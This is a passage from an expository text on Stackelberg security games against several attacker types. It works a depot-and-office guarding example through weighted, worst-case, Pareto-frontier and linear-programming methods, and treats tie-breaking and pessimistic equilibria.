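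Weighting an attacker has the same effect as scaling the defender's payoffs against that attacker, because only the product of weight and payoff enters the sum. A gang that attacks half as often therefore has the same influence on the plan as one that causes half the loss per attack. The game with the depot and the office is of the simpler kind, because the defender's loss from a successful attack on a given target is the same whichever gang carries it out, and only the weights distinguish A from B.

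### Merging the attackers into one

Methods for games with one attacker can handle several if the defender first merges them into one. Harsanyi (1968) proved in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* that the equilibria of a game in which players are unsure of one another's payoffs correspond to those of a suitable game with complete information. In security games, the Harsanyi transformation produces a single attacker whose actions are attack patterns. The payoff from a pattern is the average of the separate attackers' payoffs, weighted by each attacker's probability. If A and B are equally likely and each chooses between two targets, the merged attacker has four actions, and each action's payoff is the simple average of A's and B's payoffs.

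| A strikes | B strikes | Merged attacker expects | Defender expects to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Depot | $6.3 - 4.2x$ | $9 - 6x$ |
| Depot | Office | $5.3 - 0.6x$ | $5.1 - 1.2x$ |
| Office | Depot | $2.3 + 0.3x$ | $5.1 - 1.2x$ |
| Office | Office | $1.3 + 3.9x$ | $1.2 + 3.6x$ |

The first pattern is best for the merged attacker until $x = 5/18$, the second from there to $8/9$, and the last after that. B changes targets at $5/18$ and A at $8/9$. The third pattern is never best. At $x = 8/9$ the defender expects to lose 4.03, half of the 8.07 expected when each attacker makes one attack.

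This works because each part of the merged payoff depends on only one attacker's choice. The merged attacker therefore maximises the sum by maximising each part separately, as A and B do on their own. The probabilities scale the parts but do not change which choice maximises each one. Paruchuri and colleagues proved that solving the merged game gives the same optimal value and the same best plans as working with the attackers separately.

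The defender has to combine the attackers' attack patterns, not their payoffs. Averaging A's and B's payoffs at each target produces a fictitious attacker who expects $6.3-4.2x$ at the depot and $1.3+3.9x$ at the office, and who switches targets at $x = 0.617$. Against this attacker, the defender would choose $x = 0.617$ and expect to lose 3.42. But A would still strike the depot, so the average loss would be 4.36, compared with 4.03 at $x = 8/9$.

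The drawback of the transformation is the size of the merged table, which has a column for each of the $n^k$ attack patterns. In the Los Angeles airport game, with its four types of adversary, the separate payoff tables have 32 columns and about 25,000 cells in total, while the merged table has 4,096 columns and 3.2 million cells. Adding one more type would make the merged table eight times as large.

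The older exact method then solves one linear program for every column, each with about as many constraints as there are columns. Paruchuri and colleagues compared running times on a game in which a patrol visits two houses and a robber chooses one to burgle. With two houses and 14 types of robber, the merged table has 16,384 columns, and two methods that need it took about 1,000 seconds. The DOBSS solver, which keeps the attackers separate, took less than a tenth of a second. With four houses, the methods that used the merged table handled at most five types in half an hour, while DOBSS handled 14 types within 400 seconds. The times for the older methods exclude building the table, so they understate the total time those methods need.

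Keeping the attackers separate removes the large table, but the number of possible attack patterns is still $n^k$, so the difficulty does not disappear.

### Planning for the worst attacker

A defender who cannot estimate how likely each attacker is can try to make the largest loss as small as possible. Between 5/18 and 8/9 the loss to A falls with $x$ and the loss to B rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

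$$9 - 6x = 1.2 + 3.6x, \qquad x = 0.8125 .$$

The defender then expects to lose 4.125 whichever attacker comes. This plan also has the practical advantage that each attacker has a clear preference at 0.8125. At the ends of the range, one attacker is indifferent between the depot and the office (A at 8/9, B at 5/18), so the losses depend on which target that attacker chooses.

Under the weighted sum, when A's probability is exactly 0.375, every coverage between 5/18 and 8/9 gives an expected loss of 4.125. At any other probability, a defender who knows it can achieve a lower loss. Planning for the worst attacker therefore gives the same loss here as the best defence against the least favourable mixture of A and B.

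This rule needs no probabilities, but it makes no use of them when the defender has them. Suppose that the defender lost ten times as much from each of A's successes. The loss to A would be 36.7 even at a coverage of 8/9, and the rule would give a coverage of 8/9 however rarely A came and however often B broke into the office. The rule also requires all losses to be in the same unit, so a defender who cannot compare a stolen wallet with a bomb cannot use it.

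### Losses that cannot be added

The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department had this problem on the city's metro, where it faced fare evaders, ordinary criminals and terrorists. The metro had 70 stations and more than 300,000 weekday riders. Many stations had no turnstiles, so officers checked tickets and patrolled at random. Fare evasion cost over \$5 million a year, the system recorded 1,216 serious crimes in 2010, and a terrorist attack was unlikely but could kill many people. The attackers may also prefer different stations. A fare evader might choose a busy one, where officers are less likely to check any given ticket, and a thief might choose a quiet one with fewer officers. *Multi-Objective Optimization for Security Games* (Brown, An and colleagues, 2012) proposed a model for this case, and *An Extended Study on Multi-Objective Security Games* extended it two years later.

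Brown and colleagues objected to a weighted sum because the department might not know the probabilities and might not want to convert lives into ticket revenue. Officers given a single answer would also not see what they were giving up. The department had said it would prefer to choose from a set of alternatives.

A multi-objective security game keeps the defender's payoff against each attacker as a separate number. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good against every attacker and better against at least one. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan dominates it, and the payoffs of these plans form the Pareto frontier. With the depot and the office, the Pareto-optimal plans are the coverages from 5/18 to 8/9. Their losses to A and B lie on a straight line from (7.33, 2.20) to (3.67, 4.40), so reducing the loss to A by 1 always raises the loss to B by 0.6.

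| Coverage of the depot | Loss if A attacks | Loss if B attacks | Rule that chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/18 | 7.33 | 2.20 | Weighted sum, A's probability below 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | Worst attacker, counting losses to B double |
| 0.8125 | 4.125 | 4.125 | Worst attacker |
| 8/9 | 3.67 | 4.40 | Weighted sum, A's probability above 0.375 |

A defender could try to draw the frontier by solving the weighted sum with many different weights. In this game, every weight except 0.375 gives one of the frontier's two ends, and at 0.375 all the plans tie. If a frontier is non-convex, the weighted sum misses whole stretches of it. According to the 2014 study, a weighted version of the worst-attacker rule, like the one in the second row, was introduced to deal with such cases. Another approach is to compute a few plans, ask the decision maker which is preferable, and search near the favourite. This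 takes less computation, but the decision maker never sees the whole frontier and may miss a better plan elsewhere.

### Tracing the frontier step by step

Brown and colleagues used a different method, which they call iterative ε-constraints. The defender optimises the result against one attacker while limiting the loss to each of the others, then gradually tightens the limits. The step size ε controls how finely the method searches. The following example uses the depot and the office, with a step of 0.5.

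1. Minimise the loss to A with no limit on the loss to B. The answer is $x = 8/9$, with losses of 3.67 and 4.40.
2. Require the loss to B to be at least 0.5 lower, so at most 3.90. The best remaining plan against A is $x = 0.75$, with losses of 4.50 and 3.90.
3. Repeat with limits of 3.40, 2.90 and 2.40. The coverage falls to 0.61, 0.47 and 0.33, and the loss to A rises to 5.33, 6.17 and 7.00.
4. Require at most 1.90. No plan can achieve this, so the search stops.

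The search finds five plans spread along the frontier. It misses the end at (7.33, 2.20), but the last plan it finds is better against A and only 0.2 worse against B. Brown and colleagues proved that for every Pareto-optimal plan the search misses, it finds one that is at most ε worse against each attacker.

Several plans can be equally good against the first attacker but differ against the others. In one example, two plans both earn the defender 60 on the first objective, but one earns 40 on the second and the other earns 60. If the solver returned the plan that earns 40 on the second, the list would contain a dominated plan. The method therefore optimises the objectives one after another. It finds the best value for the first attacker, then the best value for the second among the plans that achieve it, and so on.

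With three or more attackers, the search branches because there are several limits to tighten. Each plan it finds leads to one new problem for every attacker except the first, with that attacker's limit tightened by ε and the others unchanged. If a problem has no solution, neither does any stricter version, so the search can drop all of them. It also skips any set of limits it has already tried. With $n$ attackers and a frontier of $k$ separate plans, the method solves a number of problems proportional to $nk$, while an earlier method needed a number proportional to $k^{n-1}$.

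This saving is real, but $k$ grows quickly as the number of attackers rises or ε shrinks. In random games with three attackers, 25 targets and payoffs between −10 and 10, a step of 1 gave 49 plans on average and a step of 0.1 gave 8,437. That is too many for a sheriff to read through, so the coarser search may be more useful.

Running times show the same pattern. The 2014 study compared an exact solver with an approximate one that replaces the integer program with a binary search over payoffs the guards can guarantee. With three attackers and 100 targets, the approximate solver traced the frontier in 4.5 seconds and the best exact version in 27. The number of attackers had a much larger effect. With only ten targets, both solvers took under 5 seconds for two or three attackers. With four attackers, the exact solver took 126 seconds and the approximate one 28. With five, they took 917 and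 669 seconds, and some runs reached the 30-minute limit. Neither solver finished with six attackers.

A defence is easier to compute when the attackers have similar preferences, because the defender has less to trade off between them. When the payoffs for five attackers were small random variations on a single game, the approximate solver took 32 seconds on average. With variations eight times as large, it took 1,363 seconds.

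Brown and colleagues also compared the frontier with the plan that gives every attacker equal weight. Against some attacker, a plan on the frontier beat the equal-weight plan by 1.87 on average. This is weaker evidence against equal weights than it seems, because every plan on a frontier with more than one point does worse than some other plan against at least one attacker. At 0.8125, for instance, the defender loses 1.925 more to B than at 5/18. The comparison measures how much a defender gives up by not specialising, and any compromise would give something up in this way.

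### Many attackers at once

Police forces may face more than ten kinds of crime. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2023) developed a method for such cases in *Scaling Multi-Objective Security Games Provably via Space Discretization Based Evolutionary Search*. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate plans, combines and alters them, and retains the best. Applying such an algorithm directly to coverage works badly because extra coverage on a target that an attacker was not going to strike has no effect, while a tiny change on an attractive target can make the attacker switch targets and the defender's payoff change sharply.

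Their method, SDES, avoids this in four steps.

1. **Discretisation.** Against a single attacker, the best plan makes a certain number of targets equally attractive, starting with those that are worth most to the attacker when unguarded. The order is known in advance, so one whole number describes the plan. With 20 attackers and 100 targets, the algorithm searches over 20 whole numbers instead of 100 coverage values.
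2. **Optimisation.** The evolutionary algorithm varies these numbers and favours lists that are not dominated and that lie well apart on the frontier.
3. **Evaluation.** Each list has to become a real plan before the defender can score it. For every target, each attacker who finds it attractive implies a particular coverage, and these usually disagree. A greedy procedure goes through the targets one at a time and picks one of the suggested values. It tries to keep each attacker on the target that this attacker would strike if the defender planned for nobody else.
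4. **Refinement.** At the end, the method looks for plans that achieve the same payoffs with fewer guards, and uses the guards it saves to improve the result.

SDES solved games with 20 attackers and 100 targets within 30 minutes, while the older methods handled at most eight attackers, and only with 25 targets. With three attackers the difference was small, since two of the older methods also solved games with 1,000 targets. SDES ranked first on 24 of the 26 test problems that at least one older method could finish, judged by a standard measure of how much of the payoff space the plans dominate.

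SDES does not guarantee how close its answers are to the true frontier, whereas the method of Brown and colleagues has a bound of ε. They rejected evolutionary algorithms for security in 2012 because those algorithms lack such a guarantee. Wu and colleagues prove that the greedy step in SDES reaches the frontier under a certain assumption, but they acknowledge that the assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the number of targets grows. It is also a strong assumption. When it holds, the resulting plan does as well against every attacker as a plan made for that attacker alone, so there is no conflict between attackers to resolve. For the depot and the office, this would mean losing only 3.67 to A and 2.20 to B with the same coverage, which is impossible.

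## Solving a small game exactly

With only a few targets and attackers, the defender can compute the best plan exactly by solving one linear program (LP) for each combination of targets the attackers might strike, then keeping the best result. An LP maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. Once the targets are fixed, the defender's expected payoff is linear in coverage, and so are the conditions that lead the attackers to those targets. The defender has to try every combination because the attackers' choices depend on the plan.

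### One attacker

Conitzer and Sandholm's multiple-LP method for a single attacker solves one linear program for each action the attacker might take. The small game of rows and columns needs two programs because the follower has two actions. The leader can earn at most 2 if the follower goes left and 3.5 if the follower goes right, so the leader commits to the even mix, which earns 3.5.

In a security game there is one program for each target. Suppose there are $n$ targets and $m$ guards, each of whom can protect any one target. For target $t$, the program is

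$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & D_t(c_t)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & A_t(c_t) \ge A_s(c_s) \quad \text{for every other target } s,\\
& c_1 + \dots + c_n \le m, \qquad 0 \le c_s \le 1 \ \text{ for every target } s.
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint makes $t$ a best response for the attacker, and the others describe what the guards can do. A program has no solution if no plan makes $t$ a best response. But Korzhyk (2013) points out in *Security Games* that at least one program always has a solution, because some target must be best for the attacker whatever the defender does.

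The earlier example with four targets and two guards needs four programs. They all give the equilibrium coverage, and the defender keeps the solution for target 1 because an attack there does the least harm. The coverage is the same because, in each program, the defender wants as much as possible on the target under attack. More coverage makes that target less attractive, so the defender must make the other targets less attractive too, until the guards run out. Different attackers can call for coverage on different targets, and the programs for several attackers usually have different solutions.

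Conitzer and Korzhyk later combined the separate programs into one. Its unknowns are the probabilities of each pairing of a guard assignment with a target, as if a go-between drew a pair at random and told the attacker which target to strike. The constraints ensure that an attacker who hears "target $t$" cannot gain by striking another target. Any solution is a weighted average of plans that satisfy the separate programs, and an average cannot be better than the best of them, so the answer is the same. *Satisfaction and Regret in Stackelberg Games* (2024) notes that the single program can run faster with some software, while the separate programs also give the leader's best plan for each action of the follower. A manager might use those plans to see, for example, how much payoff the defender would lose by drawing an attack away from a target with people in it. With either method, computing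 time grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

### Several attackers

With several attackers, the defender solves one program for each attack pattern. For the pattern in which attacker 1 strikes $t_1$, attacker 2 strikes $t_2$ and so on up to attacker $k$, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, D_{i,t_i}(c_{t_i})\\
\text{subject to}\quad & A_{i,t_i}(c_{t_i}) \ge A_{i,s}(c_s) \quad \text{for every attacker } i \text{ and every target } s \ne t_i,\\
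& c_1 + \dots + c_n \le m, \qquad 0 \le c_s \le 1 \ \text{ for every target } s.
\end{aligned}$$

The weights $w_i$ are the same as before. *Responding to Promises* (2024) uses the same procedure, with one program for each combination of follower actions.

The method always finds a best plan. Under any coverage, each attacker has at least one best target, so every plan satisfies the constraints of at least one pattern. The best plan is therefore a candidate in at least one pattern's program, and solving that program gives this plan or an equally good one.

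Each program has only $k(n-1)$ constraints on the attackers' preferences. In the Los Angeles airport game, that is 28 constraints per program, compared with 4,095 if the defender merged the types into one attacker. Either way, the defender must solve 4,096 programs.

The number of patterns limits the method. De Nittis and colleagues timed a similar search on random games, solving two programs per pattern because they assumed that indifferent attackers choose what hurts the defender most. Within two hours on one processor core, the search could handle two attackers with up to 65 actions each, which gives 4,225 patterns. With nine attackers, it could handle only four actions each, which gives 262,144 patterns. The defender can stop the search at any time and use the best plan found so far.

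### Solving the depot and the office

The game with the depot and the office has four patterns. If A strikes the depot and B the office, and each attacks once, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & (9-6x) + (1.2+3.6x)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & 9-6x \ge 1+3x, \qquad 1.6+4.8x \ge 3.6-2.4x, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.
\end{aligned}$$

The constraint for A requires $x \le 8/9$ and the one for B requires $x \ge 5/18$. The total loss, $10.2-2.4x$, falls as $x$ rises, so the best coverage is 8/9. The other three programs work the same way.

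| A strikes | B strikes | Coverage that leads to this | Total loss | Best coverage | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Depot | 0 to 5/18 | $18-12x$ | 5/18 | 14.67 |
| Depot | Office | 5/18 to 8/9 | $10.2-2.4x$ | 8/9 | 8.07 |
| Office | Office | 8/9 to 1 | $2.4+7.2x$ | 8/9 | 8.80 |
| Office | Depot | None | – | – | – |

The last program has no solution because the depot's coverage would have to be at least 8/9 to send A to the office and at most 5/18 to keep B at the depot. The defender uses the second program's solution, which puts the guard at the depot on eight nights in nine. The expected loss is 8.07, provided that A, who is indifferent at 8/9, still strikes the depot.

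The table below shows the loss as the guard spends more time at the depot.

| Coverage of the depot | Loss to A | Loss to B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 18.00 |
| 0.2 | 7.80 | 7.80 | 15.60 |
| Just below 5/18 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 14.67 |
| Just above 5/18 | 7.33 | 2.20 | 9.53 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.75 | 4.50 | 3.90 | 8.40 |
| Just below 8/9 | 3.67 | 4.40 | 8.07 |
| Just above 8/9 | 4.40 | 4.40 | 8.80 |
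| 1 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 9.60 |

The loss changes smoothly except where an attacker switches targets. When B leaves the depot for the office at 5/18, the total loss drops by 5.13. When A does the same at 8/9, it rises by 0.73. A search that follows the slope in small steps cannot predict these jumps. At a coverage of 0.27, for example, the slope implies that one more percentage point would reduce the loss by 0.12, but the actual reduction would be more than 5.

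### Why the defender cannot plan for each attacker separately

A defender facing only A would choose a coverage of 8/9 and lose 3.67. Against B alone, the defender would choose 5/18 and lose 2.20. These losses add up to 5.87, which would be the best possible total, but the guard cannot spend both 89% and 28% of nights at the depot.

The defender cannot avoid this by using one plan on half of the nights and the other on the rest. If the attackers know the probabilities but not which plan applies on a given night, they respond to the average coverage of 0.583. The total loss is then 8.80, which is higher than with coverage of 8/9 every night.

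The best plan against both attackers happens to be the best plan against A alone, but this is not true of every game. In De Nittis and colleagues' game with two gangs, the best joint plan earns the defender 6.32, while the plan designed for the first gang earns 5.23 and the plan designed for the second earns 4.00.

De Nittis and colleagues proved a lower bound for this shortcut. If the leader solves the game against each of $k$ followers separately and uses the plan with the highest payoff from its own follower, the total is at least $1/k$ of the best possible. This is because the best total cannot exceed $k$ times the largest separate payoff. With two gangs, the bound guarantees half of the best total, and the guard actually gets 83%. The proof works only if the leader's payoffs are zero or more, so it does not apply directly to a defender who counts losses.

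### Best-response regions

An attack pattern's best-response region is the set of plans that lead to that pattern. With the depot and the office, the regions are the intervals from 0 to 5/18, from 5/18 to 8/9, and from 8/9 to 1.

In the game with the two gangs, the guard is always at the airport, the bank or the church. We can draw each plan as a point in a triangle whose corners are the plans that keep the guard at one place all the time. The plans that make two places equally attractive to a gang lie on a straight line, and three such lines divide the triangle into three areas, one for each place the gang might attack. For the first gang, the areas meet at 54% airport, 8% bank and 38% church, where all three places are equally attractive. For the second gang, they meet at 38% airport, 54% bank and 8% church. Laying one division over the other gives regions for only six of the nine possible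 pairs of targets.

| First gang strikes | Second gang strikes | Best plan in the region (airport, bank, church) | Guard earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 35%, 51%, 14% | 6.32 |
| Airport | Bank | 35%, 51%, 14% | 5.73 |
| Church | Airport | 35%, 51%, 14% | 4.11 |
| Church | Bank | 35%, 51%, 14% | 3.51 |
| Church | Church | 38%, 54%, 8% | 1.08 |
| Bank | Bank | 54%, 8%, 38% | 0.77 |

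The first four regions meet at a single point, which is the best plan in each of them. At this point the first gang is indifferent between the airport and the church, and the second between the airport and the bank, so the guard's earnings depend heavily on which of its two targets each gang chooses.

*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) describes the regions for any number of targets and attacker types. The plans that lead a given attacker to a given target form a convex polytope, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a convex polygon. The region for a whole pattern is the overlap of one such polytope per attacker, so it is also a convex polytope. If two plans lead to the same pattern, so does any mixture of them.

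The defender's payoff is linear within each region, so it is highest at a corner. This is why the best coverage of the depot jumped from 28% to 89% when A's share of attacks passed three in eight. The inner ends of the intervals, 5/18 and 8/9, do not depend on how often each attacker comes, so the defender can find the regions once and reuse them whenever the estimates of those frequencies change.

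A linear program finds the best corner of a region without listing the others. The defender could also list all the corners and compare them, but there may be far too many. When one guard protects $n$ targets against $k$ types of attacker, each region has up to $n + k(n-1)$ boundaries (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026, *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*). With 10 targets and 5 types, that makes 55 boundaries. Nine of them are needed to fix a corner, so there are about 6.4 billion combinations to check. Most do not give a corner, and Chen, Ji and Han point out that the worst case is unlikely because each boundary involves at most two of the coverages.

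### Finding the regions without trying every pattern

Most patterns have no region when there are many attackers and few targets. Suppose one guard divides his time between two targets and 20 attackers are interested in both. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ patterns. But each attacker changes targets at most once as the first target's coverage rises from 0 to 1, so at most 20 switching points divide that range into at most 21 intervals. With three targets and ten attackers, there are 59,049 patterns, but each attacker adds at most three lines to the triangle, and 30 lines cut it into at most 466 pieces.

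Personnat and colleagues proved a general version of this for $n$ attackers (in their notation $n$ counts attackers, not targets), each of whom has $K$ possible types and $A$ actions, when the leader has $L$ actions. A pattern now gives an action for every type of every attacker, so there are $A^{nK}$ patterns. Each type has a boundary for each pair of actions, where the two are equally good. This gives fewer than $nKA^2$ boundaries in total. A known result in geometry says that $h$ flat boundaries divide a space of $L$ dimensions into a number of pieces of order $h^L$. The number of regions is therefore

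$$O\big((nKA^2)^L\big) = O\big(n^L K^L A^{2L}\big).$$

For a fixed $L$ this grows polynomially with the number of attackers, while the number of patterns grows exponentially.

To benefit from this, the defender needs a way to find the regions without testing every pattern. Personnat and colleagues do it by moving from each region to its neighbours:

1. Choose any plan and work out each attacker's best response to it. This gives the first pattern.
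2. Change the target of one attacker (or of one type of one attacker), leaving the rest of the pattern as it is.
3. Use a linear program to check whether any plan leads to the new pattern. If one does, add the pattern to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every pattern on the list until no new ones appear.
5. Solve the optimisation program for each pattern on the list, and keep the best plan.

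(The pseudocode in their appendix checks the old pattern again in step 3, but the proof beside it makes clear that the new one is meant.)

This finds every region because a chain of single changes connects any two of them. Along a straight line from a plan in one region to a plan in another, the pattern changes only where some attacker is indifferent between an old target and a new one. If several attackers switch at the same point, they can be switched one at a time, because every combination of their old and new targets is a best response there.

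In the game with two gangs, the search could start with the guard spending a third of the time at each place. The first gang then strikes the airport and the second the bank. Changing one gang's target at a time leads to three more regions (airport and airport, church and bank, bank and bank), and these lead to the remaining two. The search still tests all nine patterns, so it saves nothing in a game this small. With 20 attackers and two targets, there are at most 21 regions with 20 neighbours each, so the search needs at most 420 checks instead of solving more than a million programs.

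Attackers with identical payoffs can undo this saving. If all 20 attackers switch targets at the same coverage, then all 1,048,576 patterns are possible at that point, and the search will list them all. The bound does not count these patterns because their regions have no width. When the defender's loss does not depend on who attacks, merging identical attackers into one and adding their weights avoids the problem.

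A more serious limit is that the number of leader actions $L$ is in the exponent. In a security game, $L$ could be the number of ways to assign the guards, which is enormous. Personnat and colleagues note that their results also hold when the leader chooses a point in any closed and bounded convex set and the payoffs are linear, so the defender can choose the coverage instead. The exponent is then the number of targets, which helps when there are many attackers and only a few targets. With five targets and two attackers, however, the formula gives about 300 million but there are only 25 patterns, so the defender may as well try them all.

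## When an attacker is indifferent between targets

The defender's best coverage of the depot is 8/9, and at that level attacker A expects a payoff of 3.67 from either target. The defender loses 8.07 in total if A strikes the depot and 8.80 if A strikes the office, but A has no reason to prefer the depot.

### Why the best plan usually ends in a tie

The best plan lies at a corner of a best-response region. The boundaries that form a corner are either physical limits, such as a coverage of 0 or 1, or places where an attacker is indifferent between targets. In the example, each extra night at the depot reduces the total loss as long as A keeps striking there, so the defender adds nights until A is about to leave. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, describe ties as a "fundamentally recurring situation" for this reason.

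A plan avoids the tie only if the defender reaches a physical limit first. Suppose a successful attack on the depot were worth 20 to A instead of 10. A would then expect $18-12x$ there, which is 6 even if the depot is guarded every night. That is more than the 4 A would expect at the office. The defender would guard the depot every night and lose 7.80, and neither attacker would be indifferent.

### Stepping back from the tie

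Most of the security literature assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the target the defender prefers. The usual justification, which Kiekintveld and colleagues gave explicitly in 2009, is that the defender can bring this about with almost no loss. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) explains that "a slight adjustment in the defense policy" makes the attacker strictly prefer that target.

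This works well for the depot and the office. Stepping back from 8/9 lowers the defender's expected payoff by 2.4 per unit of coverage, or 0.024 per percentage point.

| Coverage of the depot | A prefers the depot by | Total loss if A strikes the depot | Total loss if A strikes the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/9 | 0 | 8.07 | 8.80 |
| 0.88 | 0.08 | 8.09 | 8.74 |
| 0.85 | 0.35 | 8.16 | 8.52 |
| 0.8125 | 0.69 | 8.25 | 8.25 |

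At 0.8125 the defender loses the same amount whichever target A strikes, so there is no reason to step back further on A's account. Complete insurance against A's choice costs about 0.18. (Errors in the estimated success probabilities would move the tie itself, which is an argument for a wider margin.)

In general, the defender can make every attacker strictly prefer the target the defender wants it to strike by mixing a small weight $\lambda$ of a second plan into the best plan. The second plan must be one under which every attacker already has that strict preference. In this example, a coverage of 0.5 works, since A expects 6 at the depot and 2.5 at the office, while B expects 2.4 at the depot and 4 at the office. Each attacker was at worst indifferent under the best plan, so under the mixture it prefers its target by at least $\lambda$ times its margin under the second plan. The defender's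 payoff changes only in proportion to $\lambda$.

The argument depends on two conditions, either of which can fail. The best-response region must have an interior, meaning that some plan makes all the attackers' preferences strict at once, and the attackers must be able to perceive a small difference in coverage.

### When no nearby plan works

Guo and colleagues give an example with four sites and one patrol. The patrol drives a loop past sites 1, 2 and 3 with probability $c$ and otherwise stays at site 4.

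| Site | Defender, guarded / unguarded | Attacker, guarded / unguarded | Attacker expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / −1 | −1 / 1 | $1-2c$ |
| 2 | 100 / 0 | −2 / 2 | $2-4c$ |
| 3 | 2 / −2 | −3 / 3 | $3-6c$ |
| 4 | 30 / −3 | −8 / 4 | $-8+12c$ |

At $c = 0.5$ the first three sites are all worth zero to the attacker, and site 4 is worth −2. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the attacker strikes site 2, which gives the defender 50. But the attacker strictly prefers site 3 if $c$ is slightly lower and site 1 if it is slightly higher, and in both cases the defender's payoff is close to zero. Site 2 is never the attacker's only best response, so no adjustment of $c$ guarantees an attack there. The defender can secure at best just under 8.79, by raising $c$ a little above 9/14 so that the attacker prefers site 4.

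The difficulty arises because the patrol cannot skip site 2. Guo and colleagues proved that the usual justification holds against one attacker if a guard who can protect a set of targets can also protect any subset of it, and if the attacked target already has some coverage. The defender can then leave that target out on a few rounds and change nothing else. Guo and colleagues doubt that the first condition always holds. Air marshals on a series of connecting flights cannot skip one, and a guard may protect everything within a certain radius, without being able to leave out a single target.

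With several attackers, the defence can fail even when a single guard is free to go anywhere. Suppose A and B switched from the depot to the office at exactly the same coverage. That is the only coverage at which A could strike the office while B struck the depot. A defender who minded A more at the depot and B more at the office might count on this outcome, but even the smallest change in coverage would send both attackers to the same target. The defender can therefore induce either attacker's choice, but not both at once.

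The defender can lose more if attackers also influence one another's payoffs. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, construct a game with two followers. For one setting of the game's parameter, the optimistic plan has a predicted payoff of 200 for the leader, but plans close to it yield about 50, while a quite different plan guarantees 100.

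To measure how common the problem is with one attacker, Guo and colleagues generated ten sets of 50 random games, with 400 to 800 targets and three or five patrols. The strong equilibrium overstated the payoff the defender could secure near that plan in 18% to 38% of the games, depending on the set. Another plan would have secured more in only 4% to 14% of the games. So even when the predicted payoff was too high, the plan itself was often still the best available.

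The payoffs in these games were whole numbers between −5 and 5, which makes exact coincidences more likely than with measured data. The example with the loop depends on three payoff lines crossing at a single point. If a success at site 2 were worth 2.01 to the attacker instead of 2, site 2 would be the attacker's strictly best target for coverages between about 49.75% and 50.25%. The usual defence would then be formally correct, but only for an attacker who can distinguish 50% coverage from 49.7%.

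### Attackers who see only a sample

Attackers normally learn the coverage by watching. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower who sees $N$ past assignments and treats the observed frequencies as the leader's plan.

Suppose A watches the depot for 100 nights in this way. If the true coverage is 8/9, A observes a higher share with probability 0.57 and goes to the office, and the expected total loss is 8.48. Sampling error hardly affects B, who changes targets at 5/18, far from this coverage. However long A watches, the observed share is above 8/9 about half of the time, and the expected loss settles near 8.43. At a coverage of 0.85, A mistakenly goes to the office with probability 0.16 after 100 nights, and the expected loss is 8.22. After 1,000 nights this mistake is very rare and the expected loss is 8.16.

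Muthukumar and Sahai proved that this happens generally when the leader has two actions, the best commitment is mixed, and the leader's payoff jumps at that commitment. The leader's expected payoff then stays below the promised one by an amount that does not shrink to zero as $N$ grows. They correct for this by moving the plan into the interior of the region, by a distance that shrinks as the follower sees more. In random security games with five targets and one guard, the shortfall of the adjusted plans fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, while the unadjusted plans did much worse on average, even for large $N$.

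Zero-sum games are an exception, because an attacker's mistake can only help the defender. If a success at the office were worth 6 to A, the same as the defender's loss, A would switch targets at 0.8125, where the two losses are equal, and the jump would disappear.

An attacker may also settle for a target that is nearly the best. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) assume that the follower chooses, among all actions less than $\delta$ worse than its best one, whichever hurts the leader most. Their bound on the leader's loss depends on the inducibility gap $\Delta$, the largest margin by which the leader can make any given action the follower's best. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ is smaller than $\Delta$, the leader loses at most $\delta/\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 0.2, a tolerance of 0.01 lowers the leader's payoff by at most 0.05. The proof uses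 the same mixing argument, with a weight of $\delta/\Delta$.

The example's table shows that at a coverage of 0.85, A strikes the depot even with a tolerance of 0.35, meaning that A would accept a payoff up to 0.35 below the best. Finding the best plan for a given tolerance is NP-hard in general, even against one attacker.

### The pessimistic equilibrium

A defender who will not rely on favourable ties can assume the opposite. Let $B_i(c)$ be attacker $i$'s best responses to the coverage $c$. The defender's pessimistic value is

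$$\sup_{c \in C} \; \sum_i w_i \min_{t \in B_i(c)} D_{i,t}(c_t).$$

The minimum means that every indifferent attacker chooses what hurts the defender most. The supremum is the smallest number that no plan's guarantee exceeds. It replaces a maximum because a best plan may not exist. With the depot and the office, for every coverage $x$ below 8/9 there is a slightly better one. The guaranteed loss gets arbitrarily close to 8.07 as $x$ approaches 8/9 from below, but jumps to 8.80 at 8/9.

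An attacker who may stay at home can cause the same jump. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor that is active with probability $p$ and an intruder who may attack or stay away. An undetected intrusion gives the intruder 1 and the defender −1, while a detected one gives the intruder −1 and the defender 3. The intruder attacks while $p$ is below one half, and the defender's payoff, $-1+4p$, rises towards 1 as $p$ approaches one half. At exactly one half, the intruder is indifferent and can hurt the defender most by staying away, which drops the defender's payoff to 0.

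De Nittis and colleagues compute the pessimistic value for several attackers, along with a plan whose value is within a chosen distance $\alpha$ of it. Their algorithm goes through every attack pattern.

1. **Find inseparable targets.** For each attacker, list the targets that give it the same payoff as its target in the pattern under every possible plan. Two storerooms that always share a guard could be an example. No adjustment can separate them, so the defender has to plan for the worse one.
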